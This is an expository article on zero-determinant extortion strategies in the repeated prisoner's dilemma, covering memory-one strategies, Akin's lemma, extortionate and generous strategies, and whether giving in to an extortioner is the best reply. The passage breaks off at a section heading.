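# Zero-determinant extortion and robust cooperation in repeated bargaining

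## The repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of repeated bargaining

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two parties deal with each other many times, and each time each party can either concede something to the other (cooperate) or hold out (defect). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, last revised 2025) gives the examples of two firms setting prices in the same market and two military rivals setting their defence budgets. Both firms profit if both keep prices high, but each would profit more by undercutting the other. If both undercut, both earn less than if neither had. Since the 1950s, researchers have used the game to study how self-interested parties come to cooperate when nobody can enforce a deal between them.

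Players can also cooperate on unequal terms. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can fix the relationship between the two players' long-run scores so that the other earns most by always cooperating but still earns less than the first. They called such strategies extortionate.

### One round

Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T (the temptation), and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Two cooperators get R each (the reward), and two defectors get P each (the punishment). All the numbers below use the most common values in the literature, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell of the table shows the row player's payoff, and the game is symmetric.

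| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The first condition on the payoffs, T > R > P > S, creates the dilemma. If the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does, and a player can see this without knowing the other's payoffs or reasoning. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

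The second condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that two players do better by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. Taking turns gives each player an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 per round, less than the 3 they get from steady cooperation.

### Many rounds

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity* (Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2018) reports that the players seemed to grow more cooperative over time. The mathematician John Nash replied that the experiment had tested a different, repeated game, in which a player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.

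In theory, players who know which round is last will never cooperate. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect there. Nothing they do in the round before can then affect the final one, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People mostly do not behave this way in long games, but theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming no fixed last round. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability δ, and that one player uses tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Steady cooperation with this player earns 3 a round. Permanent defection earns 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worse if δ is above 1/2. Defecting in every other round earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worse if δ is above 2/3. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is therefore worthwhile if the game's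 expected length is more than three rounds.

Press and Dyson work with the limiting case in which the game goes on indefinitely and payoffs in distant rounds count as much as payoffs now. A player's score is then its long-run average payoff per round.

### Strategies that remember one round

A strategy for the repeated game must specify a move after every possible history, so strategies can be arbitrarily complicated. Most of the work on extortion uses memory-one strategies, which look only at the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round, in the order CC, CD, DC, DD. The player's own move comes first, so CD means that the player cooperated and the opponent defected. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory brings no advantage against a memory-one player, because for any long-memory strategy there is a memory-one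 strategy that would have given both players the same scores.

Five of these strategies come up constantly.

| Strategy | Vector | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperate regardless |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Defect regardless |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Copy the other's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, ¼, 1, ¼) | Copy, but forgive one defection in four |
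| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Repeat a move that earned 3 or 5, otherwise switch |

Tit-for-tat became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. It and its generous variant are also "reactive" strategies, which ignore the player's own last move. Win-stay lose-shift takes that move into account, and Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, use it to show what the extra information makes possible. A player using this strategy keeps defecting after successfully exploiting the opponent but returns to cooperation after mutual defection.

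The generous variant's probability of forgiving a defection, q, need not be one in four, but with these payoffs it must be below 1/3 for steady cooperation to earn more than defection. Always defecting against this strategy earns an average of 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q per round, which is less than the 3 from steady cooperation as long as q is below 1/2. Defecting in every other round is a better attack. It earns 5 in the defecting round, because the generous player has just seen cooperation, and in the cooperating round it earns 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The average is (5 + 3q)/2, which is below 3 only if q is below 1/3. The general formula in Hilbe and colleagues gives the same limit for these payoffs.

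### Computing a long-run score

When two memory-one players meet, the last outcome fixes the probabilities of the next one. The game is then a Markov chain, a process that moves at random among a few states (here CC, CD, DC and DD) with odds that depend only on the current state. To find a player's score it is enough to know what share of all rounds the game spends in each state:

score = 3 × share of CC + 0 × share of CD + 5 × share of DC + 1 × share of DD.

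Take a player, Alice, whose strategy is (7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0), and a partner, Bob, who always cooperates. With Alice's move first, only CC and DC can occur. After CC, Alice defects one time in eight. After DC, Alice goes back to cooperating three times in eight. In the long run the game must leave CC as often as it returns there, so

share of CC × 1/8 = share of DC × 3/8.

CC therefore occurs in 3/4 of the rounds and DC in 1/4. Alice averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 5 = 3.5, and Bob averages ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 0 = 2.25.

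When strategies are made up only of zeros and ones, the shares can depend on how the game began. Two tit-for-tat players who both start with cooperation get 3 each every round. If one of them starts with a defection, they swap roles every round and average 2.5. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) gives the general rule that such pairs end up in a fixed cycle without errors, while any chance of error makes the shares unique and independent of the opening. If each tit-for-tat player occasionally makes the wrong move, however rarely, the pair reaches all four outcomes equally often and averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

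### Why repetition does not settle who gets how much

Repetition makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. If the players are patient enough, any division of the gains that the game can produce, and that gives both players more than P, can result from a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because they knew it long before anyone published a proof. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, states the version that the economist James Friedman proved in 1971, which covers any feasible payoffs that give each player more than some one-round equilibrium does.

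Suppose two players settle into a four-round cycle in which both cooperate for three rounds, then the first defects while the second cooperates. The first averages 3.5 and the second 2.25, just like Alice and Bob. Each also plans to defect forever if the other departs from the cycle. The second player could get 5 in one round by defecting, but would then get 1 in every later round. If the probability of another round is above about 0.71, the second player does better by staying in the cycle. The threat is credible because once both players defect for good, neither can gain by stopping alone. An even split enforced by the same threat needs a probability of only 1/2, so the unfair cycle requires only somewhat more patience. With very patient players, the division can be far more lopsided, with up to nearly 4.33 for one player and barely more than 1 for the other.

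Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes a bargaining problem as a situation with several self-enforcing deals that both sides prefer to no deal but rank differently. The repeated dilemma fits this definition because the folk theorem shows that such deals exist, with mutual defection as the no-deal outcome. Fearon accepts this basic fit but warns that the repeated dilemma represents the enforcement of an agreement better than the haggling that leads up to it. Fearon's own model puts a haggling phase before a repeated dilemma. In that model, a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, since whoever gets them will enjoy them for longer.

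### Extortion without a threat

Extortion in this setting is a biased pattern of reciprocity, and Alice's strategy is an example. An ordinary extortioner states a demand and a threat, but the players here exchange no messages and have only their moves.

Whatever Alice did in the last round, Alice is more likely to cooperate if Bob cooperated. After a round in which Alice cooperated, Alice cooperates again with probability 7/8 if Bob also cooperated and 7/16 if Bob defected. After a round in which Alice defected, the probabilities are 3/8 and 0. If Bob defects for good, both players' payoffs soon fall to 1. But Alice returns less than Bob puts in. When Bob always cooperates, Alice gains 2.5 and Bob gains 1.25 over the payoff of 1 that each would get from mutual defection, and Press and Dyson's result implies that Alice's gain is twice Bob's however Bob plays. They compare a player in Bob's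 position who realises that Alice might change course to the responder in an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both worse off.

Bob cannot detect Alice's bias from a single round, because an honest partner, meaning one that cooperates as long as Bob does, apart from occasional errors, will also defect now and then. Starting from mutual cooperation, the chance that Alice cooperates in all of the next five rounds is (7/8)⁵, slightly better than even. Over a long game with a fully cooperative Bob, she cooperates in three quarters of her moves. Bob's own score of 2.25 does not reveal the bias either, since two well-meaning but error-prone tit-for-tat players get exactly that from each other. The bias is in the frequencies of Alice's moves, which Bob needs many rounds to estimate.

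The familiar strategies don't offer an easy defence either. The table shows what each of the five earns against a copy of itself when errors are very rare, and what happens when it plays Alice.

| Strategy | With a copy of itself | Against Alice | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 3 | 1.73 | 2.47 |
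| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 1.63 | 2.25 |

A player that always defects holds Alice to no more than P, but never cooperates with anyone. Tit-for-tat holds Alice to the same score, because once both have defected, neither will be the first to resume cooperation. But it is just as strict with honest players, so a single mistake can ruin cooperation between two of them. The last two strategies recover from mistakes and cooperate fully with copies of themselves, but both let Alice take the larger share. A player that bargains automatically, with nobody watching each move, would need to resist a partner like Alice and still cooperate fully with an honest partner that has made a mistake. None of these strategies does both, and whether a player can is the central question about extortion in repeated bargaining.

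## How one player can tie the two scores together

Alice controls only her own moves, but her gain over mutual defection is always twice Bob's, however he plays. She cannot switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between, so over a long game the two kinds of switch must be equally common. Her four probabilities determine how often she switches after each outcome. So whatever Bob does, the outcomes must occur in proportions that make her two kinds of switch equally common. Alice has chosen her probabilities so that any such proportions give her twice Bob's gain.

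### A proof by counting switches

Press and Dyson used determinants to prove the result. Akin (2012) gives a much shorter proof in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Akin added this proof while revising the paper and credits it to Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

Let p1, p2, p3 and p4 be Alice's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. In some round of the game, let v1, v2, v3 and v4 be the probabilities of those four outcomes. Alice cooperates in the first two, so she cooperates in this round with probability v1 + v2. In the next round she cooperates with probability p1v1 + p2v2 + p3v3 + p4v4. Subtracting one from the other gives the change in her cooperation rate:

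change = (p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4.

Now add up the changes over N rounds. Everything in the middle cancels, and what remains is Alice's probability of cooperating at the end minus her probability of cooperating at the start. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the total can never exceed 1 in size, however long the game. Dividing by N therefore gives an average change that shrinks to zero. If v1 to v4 now stand for the long-run shares of the four outcomes,

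(p1 − 1)v1 + (p2 − 1)v2 + p3v3 + p4v4 = 0.

The vector (p1 − 1, p2 − 1, p3, p4), written p̃ in the literature, is orthogonal to the vector of outcome shares. This relation is often called Akin's lemma.

Every memory-one strategy imposes a constraint of this sort. *Controlling conditional expectations by zero-determinant strategies* (Ueda, 2020) lists the constraints for strategies whose cooperation probabilities are all zero or one. A tit-for-tat player exploits and is exploited equally often. For a win-stay lose-shift player, CD and DD are equally common. But most of these constraints on outcomes do not produce a fixed relation between the scores.

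To get one, Alice has to build p̃ out of the payoffs. In the order CC, CD, DC, DD, her payoffs are S_X = (3, 0, 5, 1) and Bob's are S_Y = (3, 5, 0, 1). Suppose that she can find three numbers α, β and γ for which

p̃ = αS_X + βS_Y + γ(1, 1, 1, 1).

Multiply each entry by the share of the matching outcome and add. The left side gives zero, by the lemma. On the right, S_X turns into Alice's average score s_X, S_Y turns into Bob's score s_Y, and the ones add up to 1. So

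αs_X + βs_Y + γ = 0.

This completes the proof. For Alice's strategy, (7/8, 7/16, 3/8, 0), p̃ is (−1/8, −9/16, 3/8, 0). This is one sixteenth of (−2, −9, 6, 0), which equals S_X − 2S_Y + (1, 1, 1, 1). So s_X − 2s_Y + 1 = 0, or s_X − 1 = 2(s_Y − 1), as claimed.

The argument assumes nothing about how Bob plays. He may remember the entire game, change his rule every round or play at random. He may even keep the average scores from converging, say by cooperating for ten rounds, defecting for a hundred, cooperating for a thousand and so on. Akin (2015), in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, handles this case by considering the values to which the averages keep returning, and the equation holds for each of them.

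The same sum limits how far Alice's expected average gain can be from twice Bob's. After N rounds, the difference is at most 16/N, which is 0.016 after a thousand rounds. In any single game, the difference between their actual average gains can be larger because of chance.

### Where the name comes from

Press and Dyson began by assuming that Bob also has a memory of one round, with probabilities q1 to q4 in the order CC, CD, DC, DD as he sees it. The long-run shares then solve a set of linear equations. Cramer's rule is a textbook formula that writes the solution of such equations in terms of determinants. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers, and it is zero whenever two columns of the grid are the same. After some rearranging, Press and Dyson arrive at this grid:

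| Last outcome | Both players | Alice only | Bob only | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p1q1 − 1 | p1 − 1 | q1 − 1 | f1 |
| CD | p2q3 | p2 − 1 | q3 | f2 |
| DC | p3q2 | p3 | q2 − 1 | f3 |
| DD | p4q4 | p4 | q4 | f4 |

The last column can hold any four numbers f1, f2, f3 and f4, and the determinant equals f1v1 + f2v2 + f3v3 + f4v4 times a common factor. Filling the column with Alice's payoffs gives her score times that factor, and filling it with ones gives the factor itself, so dividing the first determinant by the second gives her score. The same method works for Bob's score and for any combination of the two.

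The second column, p̃, does not contain Bob's probabilities because it comes from adding the chances that the next outcome is CC or CD, which sum to the chance that Alice cooperates. If she makes this column equal to αS_X + βS_Y + γ, the determinant for that combination of scores has two identical columns. The determinant is then zero, and so is αs_X + βs_Y + γ. Press and Dyson therefore called strategies that do this zero-determinant (ZD) strategies.

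This derivation has gaps that the counting proof avoids. The common factor is zero when the long-run shares depend on how the game began, as they do for two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes. The calculation also assumes that Bob plays a memory-one strategy. Press and Dyson needed one appendix to extend the result to opponents with longer memories and another to extend it to opponents who change strategy from move to move.

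ZD strategies are a thin slice of what a player could do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Akin's general formula reduces to the condition

2(1 − p2) + p4 = 3(1 − p1) + 2p3.

The solutions to one equation in four unknowns form a three-dimensional set, so a strategy picked at random will almost never satisfy the equation exactly. Of the five familiar strategies, only tit-for-tat does.

### One formula for the different kinds

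Most relations that a player would want to force have the form

s_X − O = χ(s_Y − O).

Here O is a baseline score, and Alice's distance from the baseline is χ times Bob's. To enforce the relation she sets p̃ equal to φ[(S_X − O) − χ(S_Y − O)], where φ is a positive number that she can choose within limits. Written out, her probabilities are

p1 = 1 − φ(χ − 1)(R − O)

p2 = 1 − φ[χ(T − O) + (O − S)]

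p3 = φ[χ(O − S) + (T − O)]

p4 = φ(χ − 1)(O − P).

*Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) uses this form. Because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, when χ is greater than 1 the first line requires O to be at most R, and the last line requires it to be at least P. Extortionate and generous strategies are at the two ends of that range.

| Kind | Relation | Strategy for payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
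|---|---|---|
| Extortionate (O = P, χ > 1) | s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1) | (1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4), 0) |
| Generous (O = R, χ > 1) | 3 − s_X = χ(3 − s_Y) | (1, 1 − φ(2χ + 3), φ(3χ + 2), 2φ(χ − 1)) |
| Tit-for-tat (χ = 1, φ = 1/5) | s_X = s_Y | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Equaliser (α = 0) | s_Y = O | (1 − b(3 − O), 1 − b(5 − O), bO, b(O − 1)) |

An extortionate strategy makes Alice's gain above P a fixed multiple of Bob's gain above P, called the extortion factor, χ. She never cooperates after mutual defection, so Bob must always cooperate first to end a deadlock. She sometimes defects even after mutual cooperation. Because their scores rise together, Press and Dyson concluded that Bob's best reply is to cooperate fully.

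With a generous strategy, Alice falls short of R by χ times as much as Bob does. She always cooperates after mutual cooperation and sometimes after Bob defects. Shulman (2012), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out the version with the largest possible φ, which for χ = 2 is (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). If Bob always defects against it, CD takes up 2/9 of the rounds and DD 7/9, so Alice averages 0.78 and Bob 1.89. She falls 2.22 short of 3 and he falls 1.11 short. If Bob always cooperates, both get 3.

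Despite its name, generous tit-for-tat is not generous in this sense, because it forgives a defection equally often whether or not its user has also just defected. Shulman's version of the ZD strategy is twice as likely to forgive after mutual defection as after being exploited, and that difference keeps the two shortfalls in proportion.

At χ = 1 the baseline drops out and the two scores are equal. Tit-for-tat is the χ = 1 strategy with φ at its maximum. For decades it was the only famous member of the family, and Press and Dyson remark that someone who knew only tit-for-tat might have assumed that a player could tie the scores together only on fair terms.

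Some papers define χ as the reciprocal of the extortion factor. For example, *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) multiplies the ZD player's own gain by χ, so an extortion factor of 2 appears as ½.

If both players use ZD strategies, each restricts the scores to a line, so the scores must lie where the two lines cross. Two extortioners get 1 each, because only gains of zero can satisfy both Alice's demand for a multiple of Bob's gain and Bob's demand for a multiple of hers. If Alice extorts with a factor of 3 and Bob is generous with a factor of 2, Alice gets 2.2 and Bob gets 1.4. Her gain over 1 is 1.2, three times his 0.4, and his shortfall from 3 is 1.6, twice her 0.8.

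Strategies outside this family can also link the players' results, and one of the stranger ones in Akin's classification fixes the sum of the two scores. With the usual payoffs, a player using (2/3, 1, 0, 1) holds the total at 5, though the players may split it as unevenly as 5 and 0.

### Fixing a score outright

An equaliser leaves Alice's score out of the relation (α = 0) and sets Bob's at a chosen value. The mathematicians Maarten Boerlijst, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund had already described such strategies in 1997. To hold Bob at 2, Alice can play (2/3, 0, 2/3, 1/3), which the formula in the table gives for O = 2 and b = 1/3. If Bob always cooperates, CC makes up 2/3 of the rounds and DC 1/3, so he averages 2. If he always defects, CD makes up 1/4 and DD 3/4, and he averages 5/4 + 3/4 = 2 again. Alice's average still depends on how Bob plays, and is 3.67 in the first case and 0.75 in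 the second.

She cannot fix her own score in the same way. She would get at most 1 if Bob always defected and at least 3 if he always cooperated, so no single score is possible in both cases.

The formulas show the same thing. The first two entries of p̃ cannot be positive and the last two cannot be negative. To fix her own score, Alice would need p̃ to be a straight-line function of her own payoff. That function would have to be zero or less at 3 and 0, her payoffs when she cooperates, and zero or more at 5 and 1, her payoffs when she defects. Since 1 lies between 0 and 3, the only such function is zero everywhere, which means Alice repeats her last move forever and constrains neither score. She can fix Bob's score because his payoffs are 3 or 5 when she cooperates and 0 or 1 when she defects. A falling line that crosses zero anywhere from 1 to 3 meets the sign conditions, so she can hold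 his score at any value in that range, but not outside it.

Press and Dyson suggest that two players who understand this might agree to set each other's score to 3. Neither could then profit from defecting, since neither can influence their own score.

### The free parameter

The number φ multiplies every entry of p̃, so it scales the whole equation without changing the relation between the scores. It controls how readily Alice changes her move. If φ is tiny, she nearly always repeats her last move. If it is zero, she always does, and the relation disappears. With the usual payoffs, an extortioner can set φ no higher than 1/(4χ + 1), and at that value she never cooperates right after being exploited.

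Changing φ does not move the line, but it can change where on the line the players' scores end up. Against generous tit-for-tat, an extortioner with χ = 2 averages 2.47 with Alice's φ of 1/16, 2.54 with the maximum φ of 1/9, and close to 2.43 as φ approaches zero. Chen and Fu found that against any fixed opponent, the extortioner's score either rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same as φ grows. An extortioner who wants the most points should therefore choose one extreme or the other. In a game of limited length, however, a very small φ means the scores can end up further from the line, since the bound on their distance from it after N rounds is 1/(φN).

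### An extortion factor of three

Press and Dyson's own example uses χ = 3. The largest possible φ is then 1/13, and they take half of that, 1/26. The formula for extortionate strategies gives

p1 = 1 − 4/26 = 11/13

p2 = 1 − 13/26 = 1/2

p3 = 7/26

p4 = 0.

If Bob cooperates in every round, only CC and DC can occur. Alice leaves CC with probability 2/13, or 4/26, and returns to it from DC with probability 7/26. Over the long run, departures and returns must balance, so CC and DC occur in the ratio 7 to 4. Both players cooperate in 7/11 of the rounds, and Alice exploits Bob in the other 4/11. Her average score is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and his is (7 × 3)/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 30/11 and 10/11.

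Now suppose Bob tosses a coin every round instead of always cooperating, so that all four outcomes occur. After Alice cooperates, she switches to defection with an average probability of (4/26 + 13/26)/2 = 17/52. After she defects, she switches back with an average probability of (7/26 + 0)/2 = 7/52. She therefore cooperates in 7/24 of the rounds. CC and CD each occur in 7/48 of the rounds, and DC and DD each occur in 17/48. Her average score is (21 + 85 + 17)/48 = 123/48 and his is (21 + 35 + 17)/48 = 73/48. Subtracting 1 from each leaves gains of 75/48 and 25/48, again a ratio of three to one.

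The table adds three more opponents.

| Bob's strategy | CC | CD | DC | DD | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Cooperate in every other round | 9% | 19% | 41% | 31% | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Toss a coin | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0% | 21% | 39% | 39% | 2.36 | 1.45 |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

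The mix of outcomes varies widely from row to row, but Alice's gain is always three times Bob's, apart from rounding. Bob's choices determine where the two scores fall on the line that Alice has set.

She can make the split more unequal by raising the extortion factor χ. Against a full cooperator, an extortioner earns (13χ + 2)/(3χ + 2) and the cooperator earns (3χ + 12)/(3χ + 2). At χ = 10 the split is 4.13 to 1.31. As χ grows, it approaches 4.33 to 1, the same extreme that the folk theorem allows between very patient players. Near that extreme, Bob gains almost nothing from cooperating. Press and Dyson note that this limits how greedy an extortioner can sensibly be, at least if she wants Bob to have a reason to cooperate.

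### What a longer memory can and cannot do

Bob cannot break the link between the scores by remembering more than Alice does. Press and Dyson proved that some memory-one strategy could replace his longer-memory strategy without changing either player's score. This is because Alice's next move depends only on the last outcome, so Bob's use of older history affects the scores only through how often he makes each move after each outcome.

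Suppose Bob remembers two rounds, cooperating if Alice cooperated in either of them and otherwise tossing a coin. Against the χ = 3 strategy he averages 1.74 and Alice 3.21, so the gains are still one to three. After a round in which he cooperated and she defected, he is certain to cooperate if she had cooperated in the round before, and otherwise he tosses the coin. Averaged over the whole game, he cooperates in 33/52 of such cases, or about 63%. If he instead used the memory-one strategy (1, 33/52, 1, 1/2), the scores would be the same.

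The 63% depends on Alice, however. Against a partner that always defects, the two-round Bob always tosses his coin, and the figure is 50%. No single memory-one strategy can reproduce his play against both partners. Press and Dyson's summary, "Longer memory will not give Y any advantage", is therefore correct for a game against one fixed memory-one opponent, but not for a player who faces many different ones. Such a player can use the early rounds to work out which opponent it is facing.

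Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, tested 152 such cases, each with a pair of random memory-one opponents. For each pair, they searched for the memory-one strategy with the highest average score against the two, and for the best strategy of a richer type that also considered the opponent's first two moves. The richer strategy never did worse and often did better. Its scores came from simulated games and a numerical search, so small differences may not mean much, but its advantage is what one would expect if opening moves help to tell opponents apart.

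Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014), in *The Art of War*, built a player that probes each opponent for the first ten rounds, then estimates the opponent's four probabilities and chooses its reply accordingly. It cooperates with copies of itself. In simulated populations of 100 with a 5% error rate, none of the six other strategies tested, including an extortionate one, displaced it. The player gains by treating different opponents differently. This does not contradict the theorem, because the forced relation still applies to the long-run scores in each pairing with a true extortioner.

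Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, explain that, by the theorem, a player can find a best reply to an opponent who remembers n rounds without remembering more than n rounds itself. If the opponent looks only at the player's moves, the player can find a best reply by looking only at its own last n moves. But when they let populations evolve, longer memory raised average cooperation, provided players tracked the order of their partner's moves and did not just count them.

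The theorem also assumes that Alice never changes her strategy. Shulman points out that if Bob defects in protest until Alice offers better terms, and then cooperates, he is using one strategy with a very long memory. If Alice is a program that nobody is watching, the protest only lowers both their scores. If somebody is watching and may adjust the program, Alice no longer has a fixed memory-one strategy, and Press and Dyson's proof does not apply.

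### When an extortioner falls behind

Writers on the subject commonly describe extortioners as players who never score less than their opponents, which is true when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. The forced relation alone does not guarantee this, because if the opponent scored below the mutual-defection payoff, an extortioner with a factor of three would score three times as far below it.

Whether losses are possible depends on the total that the two players earn. Mutual defection adds nothing to their combined gain over P, each round of mutual cooperation adds 2(R − P), and each round in which only one of them cooperates adds T + S − 2P. So

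(s_X − P) + (s_Y − P) = 2(R − P) × share of CC + (T + S − 2P) × share of CD and DC together.

If T + S is at least 2P, the right side cannot be negative. Since the extortioner's gain is a positive multiple of the opponent's, neither gain can be negative, and the extortioner's is at least as large. The usual payoffs meet this condition, with T + S = 5 and 2P = 2. The other standard choice in the literature is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. It always meets the condition too, which may be why the condition went largely unnoticed for a decade.

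Chen and Fu drew attention to the other case, T + S < 2P, in which a one-sided concession leaves the pair worse off in total than if neither had conceded. Their example, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, is still a prisoner's dilemma. If Alice extorts with χ = 2 and the largest possible φ, 1/8, she plays (7/8, 1/8, 1, 0). If Bob uses win-stay lose-shift, mutual cooperation dies out, because Alice eventually defects from it and they never return to it. In the long run, CD takes up 8/22 of the rounds, and DC and DD take up 7/22 each. Alice averages (−24 + 14)/22 = −0.45 and Bob (16 − 21)/22 = −0.23. Her score is still exactly twice his, as the relation requires, but because both are negative, she does worse than he does.

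A generous player never outscores its opponent as long as the two players' combined score cannot exceed 2R, and the game's definition already ensures this by requiring 2R > T + S. The extortioner's advantage, by contrast, needs an extra condition on the payoffs that some real bargains will not meet, such as those where being the only one to concede is ruinous.

Bob finishes ahead of Alice only by losing less than she does, and he could have done better by defecting throughout, which would have given him 0. To score more than that against a fixed extortioner, he has to cooperate enough to bring both scores above P, where Alice again takes the larger share.

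## Whether giving in is the best reply to an extortioner

Against an extortioner with a factor of three, Bob averages 1.91 if he cooperates in every round and 1 if he always defects. The argument for giving in has four premises:

1. Alice will not change her strategy, whatever Bob does.
2. Bob cares only about his own long-run score.
3. The two will deal with each other for long enough.
4. Nobody else is watching who might treat Bob differently because of how he deals with Alice.

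If all four premises hold, Bob should cooperate fully, since 1.91 is the most he can get. Most of the disagreement since 2012 has been about when the premises hold.

### Drifting into full cooperation

Bob can give in without considering the argument for it. Press and Dyson simulated a Bob who makes small changes to his four probabilities, always in a direction that raises his score, while Alice extorts with a factor of five. In ten runs, which differed in how easily Bob could change each probability, he always reached his maximum score of 1.59, while Alice scored 3.94. He never got stuck below his maximum in a much larger number of other runs either, but Press and Dyson had no proof that he always reaches it.

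The drift starts because a single concession can raise Bob's score. Suppose Bob always defects, then tries cooperating once after a round of mutual defection. Alice defects in that round, so he gets 0 instead of 1. But she may then cooperate for a round or more while he is defecting again, and each such round earns him 5 instead of 1. At an extortion factor of five, his one concession leads to an average of 3/7 of such a round, which gains him 12/7 points, more than the one point he gave up.

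*The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Chen and Zinger, 2014) supplied the missing proof for payoffs with 2P < T + S < 2R, which include the usual payoffs. Against any ZD strategy that makes the two scores rise together, Bob never lowers his score by raising one of his probabilities of cooperating. An adapting player therefore reaches his maximum score by any route, as long as he doesn't stop while he can still improve or slow down so much that he never reaches it.

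Outside that range of payoffs, Bob can get stuck, as *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) shows with counterexamples. In the game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, full cooperation against an extortion factor of two would earn Bob 0.56, while permanent defection earns him 0. But his first concession loses him 3 points and wins back only about 2.3 on average, so if he starts out always defecting and moves in small steps, he keeps defecting.

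### Will Alice change?

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player tries to raise his own score and takes Alice's strategy as given. A player with a "theory of mind" about Alice recognises that she has her own strategy and could change it in response to him. He can refuse her terms by defecting, which holds both their scores to 1, in the hope that she will lower her demand. Press and Dyson say that they are then playing an ultimatum game, with Alice's extortion factor as the offer.

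In the ordinary ultimatum game, a responder who wants only money should accept any positive offer, because the game ends there. Here Alice's offer stays open, and refusing it might get Bob better terms. Bob loses 0.91 a round by refusing, and an even split would give him 1.09 a round more than giving in. If Alice is sure to yield after 100 rounds of protest, Bob gains overall as long as the even split then lasts at least 84 rounds. If the chance that she yields is only one in ten, the split has to last about 830 rounds for him to gain on average.

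The case for protesting is even stronger in Press and Dyson's set-up. Only the long-run average score counts there, so a protest of any fixed length does not lower Bob's result. He should therefore test Alice before giving in if he sees any chance that she will yield. But waiting out his protest does not lower her result either, so the theory does not determine who yields first.

Their advice to Alice depends on whether she thinks Bob has a theory of mind. If he does not, she should leave her strategy running and stop watching. If he does, she should watch for signs of refusal and perhaps reduce her extortion factor, even to 1. Yet Alice is in a stronger position if she really has stopped watching, because Bob has no reason to protest if he knows she will not notice. If she keeps watching, she can offer better terms, which gives him a reason to hold out for them.

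Alice will find it hard to convince Bob that she has left, because she would make the same moves if she were still watching and had not yet yielded. Being visibly slow to change can help. In *Partners or rivals*, Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015) describe slow adaptation as a commitment device, because the slower side in effect moves first and the faster side settles for its best reply.

Bob can also commit himself, even without a theory of mind. Shulman points out that tit-for-tat, which has no theory of mind and does not adapt, answers extortion just as a player refusing an unfair ultimatum would. It defects until Alice cooperates, then cooperates again at once. Whether Bob has a theory of mind therefore seems less important than whether his refusal is fixed. If it is, and Alice is free to change, she is the one who has to adjust.

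Two players who both commit to extortionate programs always average 1 each. Committing helps a player only if the other is still free to respond. This also weakens the comparison with the ultimatum game, because that game's rules specify who makes the offer, while nothing in the repeated dilemma gives Alice that role. A commenter on the blog post *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma is an Ultimatum Game* (2012) made a related objection, asking why two players who both understood the new strategies would not end up with something like tit-for-tat.

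### An extortioner and a full cooperator are not in equilibrium

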